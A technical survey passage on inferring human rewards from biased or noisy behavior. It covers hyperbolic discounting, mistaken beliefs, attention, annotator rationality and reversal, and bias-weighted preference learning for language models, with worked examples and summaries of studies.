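With $n = 2$, for example, a person treats an 80% chance of success as a 94% chance. With $\omega = 3$, two equally likely outcomes whose values differ by 1 appear 95% and 5% likely. The same reward function leads to different behavior under different biases, so behavior can provide information about both the reward function and the bias.

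### A preference reversal

Some behavior reveals a bias even when the reward is unknown. Suppose a person values a reward $r$ that arrives in $t$ days at

$$\frac{r}{1+kt}$$

with $k = 0.2$. This is hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists and economists use to model temptation and procrastination. Offered $100 now or $110 tomorrow, this person takes the $100, because $110 tomorrow is worth only 110/1.2, or about 91.7. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days, the same person prefers the $110, which is worth 110/7.2 (about 15.3) against 100/7 (about 14.3). The preference switches when the smaller payment is five days away. Someone who chose the $110 a month ahead will therefore want to change their mind in the last few days.

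The first choice alone doesn't show that the person is biased. With a constant discount factor $\gamma$, each day of delay removes the same proportion of a reward's value, and anyone with $\gamma$ below about 0.909 would also take the $100 now. A person with $\gamma = 0.9$ is very impatient but consistent. To them, the later $110 is always worth 99% of the earlier $100, so they would also choose $100 in 30 days over $110 in 31 days.

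The two choices together rule out every constant discount rate. The first requires $110\gamma < 100$, and the second requires $110\gamma^{31} > 100\gamma^{30}$, which simplifies to $110\gamma > 100$. This holds whatever the money is worth to the person, because if the larger payment is worth $\rho$ times as much as the smaller one, a constant discount rate would require $\rho\gamma$ to be both below and above 1.

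The reversal also constrains the reward, but the constraint depends on the bias. If $k$ is 0.2, the two choices imply that $\rho$ lies between about 1.03 and 1.2. If $k$ is 0.5, the upper limit rises to 1.5. A stronger bias therefore allows a stronger preference for the larger payment, and the joint posterior includes all these combinations of $k$ and $\rho$.

A noisy person might reverse by accident, so one reversal is weak evidence. But under any constant discount rate and any $\beta$, at least one of the two choices has a probability of at most 50%, so the pair does too. The hyperbolic discounter with $k = 0.2$ and $\beta = 1$ (per dollar) makes this pair of choices 73% of the time. Ten reversals in ten trials would be over 40 times as probable for this person as under the best constant rate.

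In the earlier sections, the short-sighted person chose only when A was available immediately, and always took it for that reason. If the same person took B when both options were a month away, a simple liking for A would no longer explain the behavior well.

### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, introduce hyperbolic discounting with the same $100 and $110 example, then include it in a joint inference over rewards, beliefs and biases. A hyperbolic discounter's preferences change over time, so the model also has to specify whether the person expects this. A naive person assumes their future self will share their present preferences, while a sophisticated person predicts the change correctly.

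In the model, the expected value of an action at a delay of $d$ steps is

$$EU_d(s,a) = \frac{R(s,a)}{1+kd} + \mathbb{E}\big[EU_{d+1}(s',a')\big]$$

where $a'$ is the action the person expects to take next. The naive person predicts $a'$ with the delay still counted from today. The sophisticated person predicts it with the delay reset to zero, which is how the future self will actually decide.

The demonstrators walk through a small grid of restaurants. Alice is naive and sets out for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest path. The path passes a donut store, and when she gets close, she gives in and eats there. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to the cafe. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so the model can represent food that is tempting now and disappointing afterward.

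If Alice had only wanted donuts, she could have gone to a closer branch of the same store. The learner therefore infers that she is either very noisy or naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donuts, or she wouldn't have headed for it. But she can't value it so much more that she could have resisted the donuts. The limits on $\rho$ in the money example follow the same pattern.

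False beliefs can also explain a person's choices. Suppose a noodle shop on Beth's route is closed. She may have been avoiding the donuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. Evans and colleagues put independent uniform priors on the person's rewards, beliefs, noise level, discount parameter $k$ and type (unbiased, naive or sophisticated). They then approximate the continuous quantities with a grid and compute the exact joint posterior over it.

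In one example, a person visits the donut store twice and the cafe once. A model that allows for time inconsistency can explain the donut visits as temptation, so the person's preference remains uncertain, with a posterior probability of 0.59 that they prefer the cafe. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the cafe visit as noise. The 0.59 depends on the priors and rises if high noise is assumed to be less likely.

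Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with human judgments. In the first experiment, 120 people rated possible explanations of Alice's or Beth's route after seeing earlier visits that suggested she preferred the cafe. The highest-rated explanations were that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. In the second, 31 people explained Alice's route and 40 explained Beth's in their own words, without seeing the earlier visits. The model and the participants agreed on the three most plausible kinds of explanation, and both ranked false beliefs and ordinary preferences above time inconsistency. Time inconsistency scores lower in the model because it explains the routes only for a narrow range of rewards.

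In the third experiment, 54% of 50 participants said that the person with two donut visits preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues compare this with the model's 59%, but the comparison is weak. They report a 95% interval of 7 points either way, which includes an even split, and 50 yes-or-no answers would normally give an interval of about 14 points. The share of people who give an answer also differs from how confident each of them is in it. More fundamentally, agreement with human observers doesn't establish that the inferred preferences are correct, and Evans and colleagues call for other standards of evaluation.

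### What remains ambiguous under hyperbolic discounting

Even a learner that knew the person's type, $k$ and $\beta$ exactly might not be able to infer the reward. Skalse and Abate (2025) prove this in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* for naive and sophisticated Boltzmann demonstrators in tasks that always end within a fixed number of steps. They show that behavior determines the reward only up to changes that shift the values of all actions in a state by the same amount, because such shifts leave the Boltzmann probabilities unchanged.

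If the person discounts at a constant rate, this ambiguity is harmless because the shift also leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If they discount in another way, two reward functions can produce identical behavior but have different optimal policies under a constant rate $\gamma$. Skalse and Abate show that every reward function has such a counterpart in almost any environment where actions affect what happens next, unless the weight the person gives to the next step equals $\gamma$. More demonstrations in the same environment don't resolve the ambiguity.

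Their gym example shows how this can happen. The rewards are −1 for buying a membership, −16 for exercising, 30 for enjoying the benefits afterward and 0 for going home. With $k = 1$, the full plan is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$ at the start, so a naive person buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so the person goes home.

Now suppose someone else enjoys buying the membership (+1), mildly dislikes exercise (−1) and gets no benefit from it (0). For this person, too, buying is worth 1 more than going home and exercising is worth 1 less, so both people behave identically at every $\beta$. But if we judge what is good for them using $\gamma = 0.9$, the first person should exercise and the second should buy the membership and go home. We can infer the reward of exercising plus half of the later benefit from their behavior at the gym, but the recommendation depends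 on the reward of exercising plus nine tenths of that benefit.

Evans and colleagues can still draw conclusions in their grid because they restrict the rewards to bounded intervals and tie them to restaurants instead of allowing any reward for any step. Changing the timing could also distinguish the two gym members. If they had to commit a day in advance to exercising, the session would be worth $-16/2 + 30/3 = 2$ to the first and $-1/2$ to the second. Choosing a month ahead served the same purpose in the money example.

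### Beliefs about the effects of actions

A person can also plan sensibly from a mistaken belief about what their actions do. Someone who skids on an icy road may have wanted to stop and expected the brakes to work. In the model, the transition probabilities the person believes, $\hat{T}(s,a,s')$, replace the real ones.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) frames the full problem as estimating the reward, the person's beliefs about the dynamics and the real dynamics together. This is difficult because an optimistic belief about the dynamics can explain the same behavior as a reward. If a person keeps walking toward a square, the square may be valuable to them, or they may think it leads somewhere valuable. Gong and Zhang (2020) point out in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* that the problem also affects feedback on a robot's behavior,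 because the person judging the robot may be wrong about how its actions work.

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, address this with a prior that favors accurate beliefs. Up to a constant, their log posterior is

$$\sum_t \log P(a_t \mid s_t, R, \hat{T}) + \lambda \sum_t \log \hat{T}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The first sum is higher when the reward and beliefs make the observed actions look sensible. The second is higher when the beliefs predict what happened. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how accurate the learner assumes the person's beliefs are. When $\lambda$ is near zero, the person may believe almost anything, while a high $\lambda$ forces the beliefs to match the observed transitions.

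They tested three values of $\lambda$ on 100 demonstrations in a 5-by-5 gridworld whose only goal was the upper right corner. The learner expressed the reward as shares that add up to 1, so the goal's true share was 1. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the estimated share was only 0.21, and some of the rest went to squares far from the goal. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 and 10, it was 0.43 and 0.41, and most of the rest went to neighboring squares. The learner with the weak prior also inferred that the demonstrator expected impossible diagonal moves, mostly toward the goal. Because of the confound, it replaced part of the reward with false optimism.

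Wei and colleagues leave biased human demonstrators to future work. Their gridworld results therefore show that a prior favoring accurate beliefs helps when the demonstrator's beliefs are accurate, but not that the method can detect wrong beliefs. Wei and colleagues note that approximating the full posterior is feasible, but they compute only the most probable combination of reward and beliefs, so their results don't show how much uncertainty remains.

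Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, study people with wrong beliefs about how their actions affect the world. They first watch a person perform tasks with known rewards and find the believed dynamics that best explain the person's actions. They then use these dynamics to infer the reward in a new task. In a simulated gridworld with a severely mistaken demonstrator, this two-step method recovered accurate rewards, while a learner that assumed the demonstrator's beliefs were correct did not. A third learner, which inferred rewards and beliefs simultaneously, did better than chance but much worse than the two-step method.

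One task with a known reward isn't enough to infer what a person believes their actions do, because the best-fitting belief may be that every action leads straight to the goal, which would make any behavior look reasonable. With several goals, the same beliefs must explain movements in different directions, and in the simulations the estimates became more accurate as the number of tasks increased. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that people only mix up the effects of real actions. Under this assumption, a person may think that pressing left does what pressing right really does, but not that it does something no action could do. This improved the estimates when the person's beliefs were fairly close to reality.

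Twelve people then played *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in nine places, giving nine tasks with known rewards. The beliefs that best fit their play described a slower game than the real one, which is consistent with players underestimating gravity. The software used these beliefs to infer where a player was trying to go, then chose the action that would get there in the real game. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

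This evidence is indirect because nobody knows what the players believed. A player who understood the physics but reacted late might look like someone who expected a slower game, and the help might work equally well for both. The study also measured how well the software assisted players whose goal could have been given to it directly, and tested reward inference only in simulation.

### Limited attention

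A driver may know that ice is slippery and still fail to take a particular patch into account. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model this as planning with some of the objects left out. At the start of a trip, the driver selects a set of objects $C$ and then acts as if nothing else were there. The probability of selecting a set is

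$$P(C \mid s) \propto \exp\big(V(s, \pi_C) - |C| + H_\lambda(s, C)\big)$$

Here $V(s,\pi_C)$ is how well the resulting plan would actually turn out, $|C|$ is the number of objects the driver must keep in mind, and $H_\lambda$ is a bias toward or away from certain kinds of object. The weights $\lambda$ are the unknown parameters and are unrelated to Wei and colleagues' $\lambda$. Because the learner can't observe which objects the driver selected, it sums the probability of the trip over all possible sets of objects.

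Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with random biases on a small road with ice, traffic cones and parked cars, and observed 125 trips by each. They recovered the biases about ice and cones well, but the one about parked cars less accurately. Hitting a parked car loses the driver 100 points and ends the trip, so most drivers pay attention to parked cars whatever their bias. A bias is hard to infer if its consequences are so severe that the driver rarely acts on it.

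They also checked whether a change in the reward could imitate inattention. For a driver who tended to ignore ice, they fitted an added reward for driving on ice between cones, along with the noise level and discount rate. The fitted model was too noisy, sometimes missed the goal, and visited mainly the first of two ice patches, whereas the original driver visited both about equally often. A more flexible reward function might have come closer, but the result shows that inattention can produce behavior that a simple change in reward does not reproduce.

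The larger test used ten real traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, with an artificial driver controlling one car. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 215 drivers whose attention depended on how other vehicles were moving. They reliably recovered each driver's biases from 80 trips, or 12 minutes of driving, which was the smallest amount of data with which the method converged.

All the drivers were artificial, and the data came from the same model of attention that the learner used. The learner also knew the reward and returned a single best estimate of the biases. The tests therefore show that attention can be inferred when the reward is known and the model is right. Banerjee and colleagues name inferring rewards and attention together as a next step.

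### When a bias makes behavior more informative

Chan and colleagues found that a biased person can reveal more about their values than a perfectly rational one if the learner knows the bias. They simulated demonstrators in 20 random environments with ten states each and computed the exact posterior over 64 possible reward functions. They measured log loss, the negative logarithm of the posterior probability of the true reward. With 30 observed steps, every kind of bias they tried except loss aversion had at least one setting that produced a lower loss than rational behavior, and strong optimism produced the lowest loss.

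A biased person's behavior can reveal more about their reward function than a rational person's when the rational person would do the same thing under several reward functions but the biased person would not. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead always merged between two other cars. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead merged under some rewards, but left the road to overtake when they cared enough about speed.

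| Planning horizon | Log loss | Equivalent probability of the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 25% |

With four equally probable rewards, a learner that has seen no behavior gives the true one a probability of 25%, so the most far-sighted drivers revealed almost nothing about their reward. The figure for three steps would be expected if two of the rewards led to one kind of behavior and two to the other. The figure for five steps fits a split in which one reward led to one kind of behavior and the remaining three led to the other.

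Chan and colleagues also prove that noise can be informative. If A is better than B by either 1 or 2, a rational demonstrator chooses A in both cases, but a Boltzmann demonstrator chooses it more often when the difference is 2, so an observer can infer the size of the difference from the exact choice frequencies. This requires knowing $\beta$, because raising $\beta$ has the same effect on choices as scaling up the reward.

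The harm from assuming the wrong model was larger than these gains. When the learner assumed a Boltzmann demonstrator with $\beta = 10$ but the person had a systematic bias, the log loss could be worse than with no inference. In one gridworld, a myopic person walks to a small nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. The Boltzmann learner concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

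Approximately correct models did much better. In many cases, a learner with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still outperformed the Boltzmann learner. Learners even benefited from a model that confused two forms of myopia, a low discount factor and a short planning horizon. This suggests that a coarse grid of bias strengths may often be good enough for joint inference. But Chan and colleagues didn't test joint inference. Each of their learners used one fixed model, and all their demonstrators were simulated. A later section discusses how to weigh rival kinds of bias against each other.

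### Consistent deviations without a named bias

People also deviate in ways that have no established name. Someone may take a slightly longer route to work every day out of habit. The Boltzmann model treats each day's choice as a separate draw, so if the reward is known, it predicts the shorter route on the fifth day no matter which route the person took on the first four.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, assume instead that a person draws a whole policy once and then keeps to it:

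$$P(\pi) \propto \exp\big(\beta J(\pi)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state, and $J(\pi)$ is its expected total reward. Policies with higher expected reward are more probable, but the person keeps the same policy throughout, so observing a few actions changes the prediction for later ones. The formula multiplies an initial weighting of policies, which Laidlaw and Dragan choose to favor people who nearly always do the same thing in the same situation.

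Suppose a person chooses between two routes, and $\beta$ times the difference in reward is 2. The Boltzmann model gives the worse route a probability of 11.9% every day. With Laidlaw and Dragan's weighting, the policy distribution gives it 20% at first and 93% after the person has taken it four times.

Computing this distribution is hard in larger tasks because there are so many possible policies. Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network to turn short random vectors into policies that perform well and differ from one another. They then either infer which vectors fit the person's actions or train a second network to predict the person's next action from the earlier ones.

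They tested this on recordings of people playing *Overcooked* together in three kitchen layouts. The Boltzmann model predicted the players' actions no better than chance. The policy distribution did almost as well as a model trained on recordings of other people in the same kitchens, even though it had only a single game of under three minutes to adapt to each player. It needed no human training data, but it needed the reward function, which is clear in a game with a score.

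Laidlaw and Dragan expect better predictions to improve reward inference too, but leave this to future work. The two-option example suggests that ten choices of A would no longer count as ten independent pieces of evidence, because they may all come from one habit. If $J$ is the average reward per choice, always taking A is $e^{\beta}$ times as probable when A is the better option as when it is the worse one. Repeating the choice can at most establish that the person always takes A, so the probability that A is better never exceeds 62.2% at $\beta = 0.5$ or 99.3% at $\beta = 5$. The ordinary Boltzmann model gives these same probabilities after one choice.

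This protection applies only to repetitions of the same decision. If a short-sighted person takes the immediate option in ten unrelated decisions, the policy distribution treats these as ten separate habits, and each one counts as new evidence that the person values the immediate option more. A model with a discount parameter can explain all ten choices by the same short-sightedness.

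## Demonstrators and feedback of unequal quality

Preference datasets usually pool the choices of many people, some more careful than others. If the learner uses one $\beta$ for everyone, it gives careless people's choices too much weight and careful people's too little. The obvious correction is a separate rationality level $\beta_i$ for each person $i$, but someone who has answered only a few questions gives little evidence about their own $\beta_i$. A hierarchical model supplements it with evidence from everyone else. It treats each $\beta_i$ as a draw from a population distribution whose parameters $\eta$, such as its average and spread, are also unknown:

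$$P(R,\beta_1,\dots,\beta_N,\eta \mid D) \propto P(R)\,P(\eta)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\beta_i\mid\eta)\,P(D_i\mid R,\beta_i)$$

Here $D_i$ is the behavior of person $i$. Marginalizing over all the $\beta_i$ and $\eta$ leaves a distribution over rewards.

Suppose we already know from other people's choices that A is worth 1 more than B, and a newcomer chooses A three times out of three. Taken alone, these choices are best fit by an infinite $\beta$. But if one person in five is careful ($\beta = 5$) and the rest are careless ($\beta = 0.5$), the probability that the newcomer is careful is only 50.4%. If four in five are careful, it is 94.2%. The mix of careful and careless people in the population matters less as the newcomer answers more questions.

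### Ratios of rationality under a shared reward

The formula above has one reward function $R$ for everyone. Person $i$'s log-odds of choosing option $x$ over option $y$ are then

$$\beta_i\,[R(x) - R(y)]$$

Dividing one person's log-odds by another's cancels the difference in reward between the two options and leaves the ratio of their rationality levels. If one annotator chooses A over B 90% of the time and another does so 60% of the time, their log-odds are $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ and $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$, so the first annotator is 5.4 times as rational as the second. The individual levels can't be identified because the choices don't determine the scale of the reward.

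Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues (2024), in *Relatively Rational*, use this fact in a learning algorithm that estimates both the values of the options and the relative rationality of the people comparing them, without extra calibration data. They tested it on a task where people advise an agent on its actions and the agent uses the learned values as rewards. They report that it outperformed methods that assume everyone is equally rational.

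Assuming equal rationality can cause bad decisions even when the learner ranks the options correctly. Suppose A is worth 1 more than B, and B is worth 2 more than C. The careful annotator compares A with B and chooses A 90% of the time. The careless one compares B with C and chooses B 69% of the time. A learner that sets $\beta = 1$ for both infers differences of 2.20 and 0.81, so it prefers an even chance of A or C to a guaranteed B. The guaranteed B is better, because it is worth 2 more than C, while the gamble is worth only 1.5 more than C on average.

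In this example, letting the two levels differ would not be enough, because the annotators judged different pairs. The learner also needs some overlap, such as both annotators comparing A with B.

### Rationality or strength of preference

If each person may have a separate reward function $R_i$, we can infer only the product $\beta_i R_i$ from behavior. The data fit equally well if the first annotator is 5.4 times as rational as the second, cares 5.4 times as much about the difference between A and B, or is twice as rational and cares 2.7 times as much.

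More comparisons can refute the assumption of a shared reward but cannot resolve this ambiguity. If the first annotator also chooses B over C 80% of the time, the second should do so 56.4% of the time if they share a reward. A very different frequency would show that their tastes differ or that their rationality depends on the question. Even if the frequency matches, the second annotator may have the same tastes as the first but care less about everything.

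The difference matters when a decision affects both people. Suppose the second annotator instead chooses B over A 60% of the time. The same choice data would then fit two explanations. If the annotators care equally and differ only in rationality, the first gains as much from A as the second loses, so the total reward is the same for both options. If they are equally rational, the first annotator's preference is 5.4 times as strong, so A has the higher total.

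Researchers who model consumer and travel choices have debated the same problem using the terms scale and taste. Their mixed logit model gives each person their own weights on attributes such as price and travel time, drawn from a population distribution. According to *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, most applications use a multivariate normal distribution. The generalized model also lets scale vary between people. A person's scale multiplies all of their weights by the same factor, as $\beta_i$ does.

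*Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* (Hess and Rose, 2012) accepts that people differ in scale, but argues that attempts to separate these differences from differences in taste are misguided. Suppose half of travelers have a weight of −1 on both cost and delay, and the other half have −2 on both. The second group may have the same tastes as the first but choose more consistently, or it may dislike both cost and delay twice as much.

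Hess and Train (2017) extend the argument to several families of models and conclude that none of them separates scale from other reasons why people's weights vary together. A model that attributes all such correlation to scale would therefore classify travelers who strongly dislike both cost and delay as unusually consistent choosers. A hierarchical model of $\beta_i$ with a shared reward has the same weakness. Its posterior over each person's rationality may be narrow, but only because the model rules out differences in how much people care.

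Normalizing each person's reward does not by itself make their errors comparable. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Liu, 2026) jointly estimates one decision-maker's utility function and the scale of their errors from pairwise comparisons. For one person, the size of the errors has a definite meaning once a convention fixes the utilities of the best and worst outcomes. Using that convention to compare errors across people assumes that everyone cares equally about the gap between best and worst.

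### Reward bias and noise in IRLEED

People can also differ in which mistakes they make. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, present a method called IRLEED that gives each demonstrator a reward bias as well as a noise level. The true reward is a weighted sum of features, $\theta^\top f(s,a)$. Demonstrator $i$ acts on a distorted version of it, $(\theta + \epsilon_i)^\top f(s,a)$, and chooses actions with probability

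$$\pi_i(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta_i\, Q^{\text{soft}}_{\theta+\epsilon_i}(s,a)\big)$$

The vector $\epsilon_i$ is the systematic bias, and $\beta_i \geq 0$ sets the noise. As in Carreno-Medrano et al., the soft values account for the demonstrator's future noise.

IRLEED starts with estimates of $\theta$, $\epsilon_i$ and $\beta_i$, and computes the policy they imply for each demonstrator. It then calculates $d_i$, the average features in that person's demonstrations minus those the computed policy would produce. If someone drives on grass more often than the policy predicts, for example, the grass component of $d_i$ is positive. The log-likelihood $\mathcal{L}$ has the gradients

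$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \sum_i \beta_i d_i, \qquad \nabla_{\epsilon_i} \mathcal{L} = \beta_i d_i, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \beta_i} = (\theta + \epsilon_i)^\top d_i$$

The first gradient moves the shared reward toward features that the demonstrators collected more often than predicted, giving more weight to demonstrators with a high $\beta_i$. The second adjusts each demonstrator's bias to fit that demonstrator alone. The third raises $\beta_i$ if the demonstrator earned more of their own perceived reward than the policy would, and lowers it if they earned less. IRLEED then recomputes the policies and repeats these steps.

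Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true $\theta$ maximizes the likelihood, but other values do too, because adding any vector to $\theta$ and subtracting it from every $\epsilon_i$ leaves the predictions unchanged. In the extreme case, $\theta$ is zero and each person's "bias" is their entire reward. The gradients do not prevent this. The gradient for $\theta$ is the sum of those for the $\epsilon_i$, so $\theta$ stops changing once every bias fits its demonstrator, whatever value $\theta$ has at that point.

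In the versions that use neural networks, IRLEED therefore penalizes the squared size of the biases. If the perceived rewards are held fixed and every demonstrator is penalized equally, the total penalty is smallest when the shared reward is the average of the perceived rewards, so a bias common to all demonstrators would become part of the inferred reward. In the gridworld tests, Beliaev and Pedarsani drew each demonstrator's bias independently from a distribution centered on zero, so the biases tended to cancel out.

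Those tests covered 121 combinations of noise and bias, with five demonstrators in each and 40 trajectories per demonstrator. The baseline was maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which treats all the demonstrations as one expert's and can at best match their average performance. IRLEED's policies did 30.3% better than the baseline's on average. The advantage was largest for demonstrators with strong biases and little noise. In one example, the demonstrators visited the top left corner of the grid too often, and the baseline overestimated that corner's reward. IRLEED largely removed this error.

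The experiments on larger tasks include two more baselines. IQ assumes a single expert and learns one Q-function, from which it derives both the reward and the policy. ILEED, an earlier method, estimates each demonstrator's expertise but ignores reward bias and the environment's dynamics. The table gives their results in *Lunar Lander* when they learned from recorded data alone. Each figure is the average return divided by the average return of the best of three simulated demonstrators.

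| Demonstrators | ILEED | IQ | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy and biased | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.34 |
| Noisy only | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.18 |
| Biased only | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.14 |
| Neither | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

IRLEED did best whenever the demonstrators were imperfect, with almost no loss in performance when they were perfect. The gains were less consistent in *Cartpole*, a simpler pole-balancing task, where IRLEED and ILEED tied at 1.05 for demonstrators who were only biased.

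Beliaev and Pedarsani's only human data came from two Atari games, for which they combined recordings of skilled players with those of a trained program. On the combined data, IRLEED scored 910 in *Space Invaders*, compared with 755 for IQ and 802 for ILEED. In *Qbert*, it scored 9,336, compared with 8,182 for IQ and 5,511 for ILEED. But the human players had scored higher than the program, and their recordings were harder to learn from because the colors and sampling rates differed from those in the simulator. The results suggest that IRLEED can use mismatched data, but they are weak evidence that it models human error.

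IRLEED returns a single estimate of the reward rather than a posterior. Beliaev and Pedarsani tested reward recovery only in the gridworld, and they do not guarantee that IRLEED's estimate will be closer to the truth than one from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

### Choosing whom to ask

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) shows that when teachers differ in rationality, a learner that can choose whom to ask is often better off asking someone other than the most rational teacher. The learner knows every teacher's $\beta$ and assumes that all teachers share a reward. It draws two options at random and calculates, for each teacher, how accurate its beliefs would be on average after hearing that teacher's answer. It then asks the teacher with the best expected result, updates its beliefs and repeats.

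The best teacher depends on what the learner still needs to find out. If A is either 1 better or 1 worse than B, a teacher with rationality $\beta = 4$ picks the better option 98.2% of the time, and one with $\beta = 1$ only 73.1%. Once the learner knows that A is better but not by how much, the less rational teacher is more useful. Chan and colleagues showed that noisy choices reveal the size of a difference. If A is better by either 1 or 2, the teacher with $\beta = 1$ chooses A 73.1% of the time when the difference is 1 and 88.1% when it is 2, while the teacher with $\beta = 4$ chooses A at least 98.2% of the time either way.

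Barnett and colleagues tested this in a simulated restaurant recommendation task with three features and 21 teachers, whose $\beta$ ranged from 0 to 4. Over 100 questions, their method learned the reward more accurately than methods that always asked the most rational teacher, picked a teacher at random, or always asked one with $\beta = 1$. It tended to start with highly rational teachers, who reveal which option is better, and move to less rational ones as its estimate of the reward became more certain.

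This benefit again depends on knowing $\beta$, and Barnett and colleagues leave estimating it together with the reward to future work. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) adds differences in teachers' cost and expertise, and lets the learner decide when to ask as well as whom.

Barnett and colleagues also prove that the learner's beliefs converge to the true reward if every teacher has a positive, finite $\beta$. The same proof would work for a known negative $\beta$, since the learner could reverse that teacher's answers. The problem is difficult when the learner doesn't know whether a teacher is answering in reverse.

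### Annotators who answer in reverse

An annotator may misread the instructions and mark the worse option every time. A negative $\beta_i$ describes this behavior because it makes the worse option more likely to be chosen. Reversed answers contain as much information as correct ones, unlike careless answers, which contain little.

To detect such a person, the learner compares their answers with everyone else's. Suppose nine annotators agree on ten equally clear comparisons, and a tenth disagrees with them on nine. If the nine are right and $\beta_{10}$ cannot be negative, the best explanation is that the tenth annotator answers at random, which gives these answers a probability of 1 in 1,024. They are about 40 times as probable if the tenth annotator chooses the wrong option 90% of the time.

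This shows that the tenth annotator answers in the opposite direction to the others, but not which side is right. Reversing the reward and the sign of every $\beta_i$ leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged:

$$(-\beta_i)\,\big[(-R(x)) - (-R(y))\big] = \beta_i\,[R(x) - R(y)]$$

Either the nine demonstrators or the tenth may therefore be the ones who are reversed. With a single demonstrator, we can't even decide by assuming that the majority is right.

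Choosing between these explanations requires a prior assumption that most people answer in the intended direction. If each person independently has a probability $q$ of answering in reverse, and $m$ people disagree with $n$ others, the odds that the group of $m$ is right are

$$\left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^{m-n}$$

With $q = 10\%$, a two-to-one majority has 9 to 1 odds of being right, and a nine-to-one majority has odds of about 43 million to 1. With $q = 50\%$, the odds are even however large the majority.

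The very high odds also depend on people making this error independently. If there is a 1% chance that the interface swapped the two buttons for everyone, the probability that the majority is right can't exceed 99%, no matter how many annotators agree. The odds also depend on the annotators sharing a reward, because an annotator who wants the opposite of what the others want gives the same answers as one who misread the instructions.

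### Rationality that varies by response

On some questions, most people make the same mistake for psychological reasons. In one experiment, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and were asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most chose the second, although it cannot be more probable than the first. A method that assumes the majority is right would treat the few correct answers as errors.

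Horter and colleagues use this example to motivate a method that sets $\beta$ separately for each response in language-model training. Ghosal and colleagues had already fitted a separate $\beta$ to each type of feedback, but that treats all comparisons alike. Horter and colleagues instead use a language model as a judge to estimate the probability $D_f$ that a cognitive bias influenced the chosen response, and set

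$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-k(\tau - D_f)\big)}$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold and $k$ sets how sharply $\beta$ falls around it. In their main experiment, $k = 30$ and $\tau = 0.4$. A choice with a 30% estimated probability of bias gets $\beta = 0.95$, and one with a 50% probability gets 0.05. The formula therefore works almost like a filter that keeps some comparisons and discards others. A reward model learns from the weighted comparisons, and reinforcement learning then trains a language model to produce answers with a high learned reward.

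Horter and colleagues took questions from two datasets designed to elicit cognitive biases. They paired each question's correct or least biased answer with a biased one and simulated the annotators' preferences, usually with three biased choices for every correct one. The larger dataset, CogBias, covered 29 kinds of bias and had 2,900 test questions. The table shows how often the model gave the correct answer after training. Before training, it did so 42.4% of the time.

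| Biased choices per correct choice | β fixed at 1 | β varied by response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Other fixed values of $\beta$ did no better with three biased choices per correct one, as the Boltzmann formula predicts. If a biased answer wins three comparisons out of four, any positive constant $\beta$ gives it the higher reward. When $\beta$ varies, the correct answer gets the higher reward only if $\beta$ is more than three times as large in the comparisons it wins as in those it loses. With five biased choices per correct one, $\beta$ must be more than five times as large.

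The judge must therefore tell the two kinds of answer apart, and the results depended on whether it could. The rate of correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points over the fixed baseline for the 21 biases where the judge's accuracy was above 85%, but by at most one point for the four where it was below 55%. On some biases, the judge systematically scored the correct answer as the biased one. Horter and colleagues corrected this by reversing its scores, using 20 labeled examples per type of bias to find the right direction. These labels serve the same purpose as the majority assumption does for a reversed annotator.

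They also added random noise to the judge's scores and found that the changes in $\beta$ still helped more than they harmed on average, even when the judge's accuracy fell to 57%. But they only recalculated $\beta$ and did not retrain the model, so this doesn't show that a model trained with such a poor judge would remain accurate.

The smaller dataset, BRU, had 205 questions, 21 of them for testing. The method reached 49.2% accuracy, compared with about 10% for fixed values of $\beta$. Its improvement of 8.3 percentage points over the untrained model was not statistically significant. Another test on BRU suggests that $\beta$ should depend on the response as well as the question. When $\beta$ depended only on how likely the question was to provoke a bias, the model did no better than with a fixed $\beta$, because the formula discounted correct answers to difficult questions along with biased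 ones.

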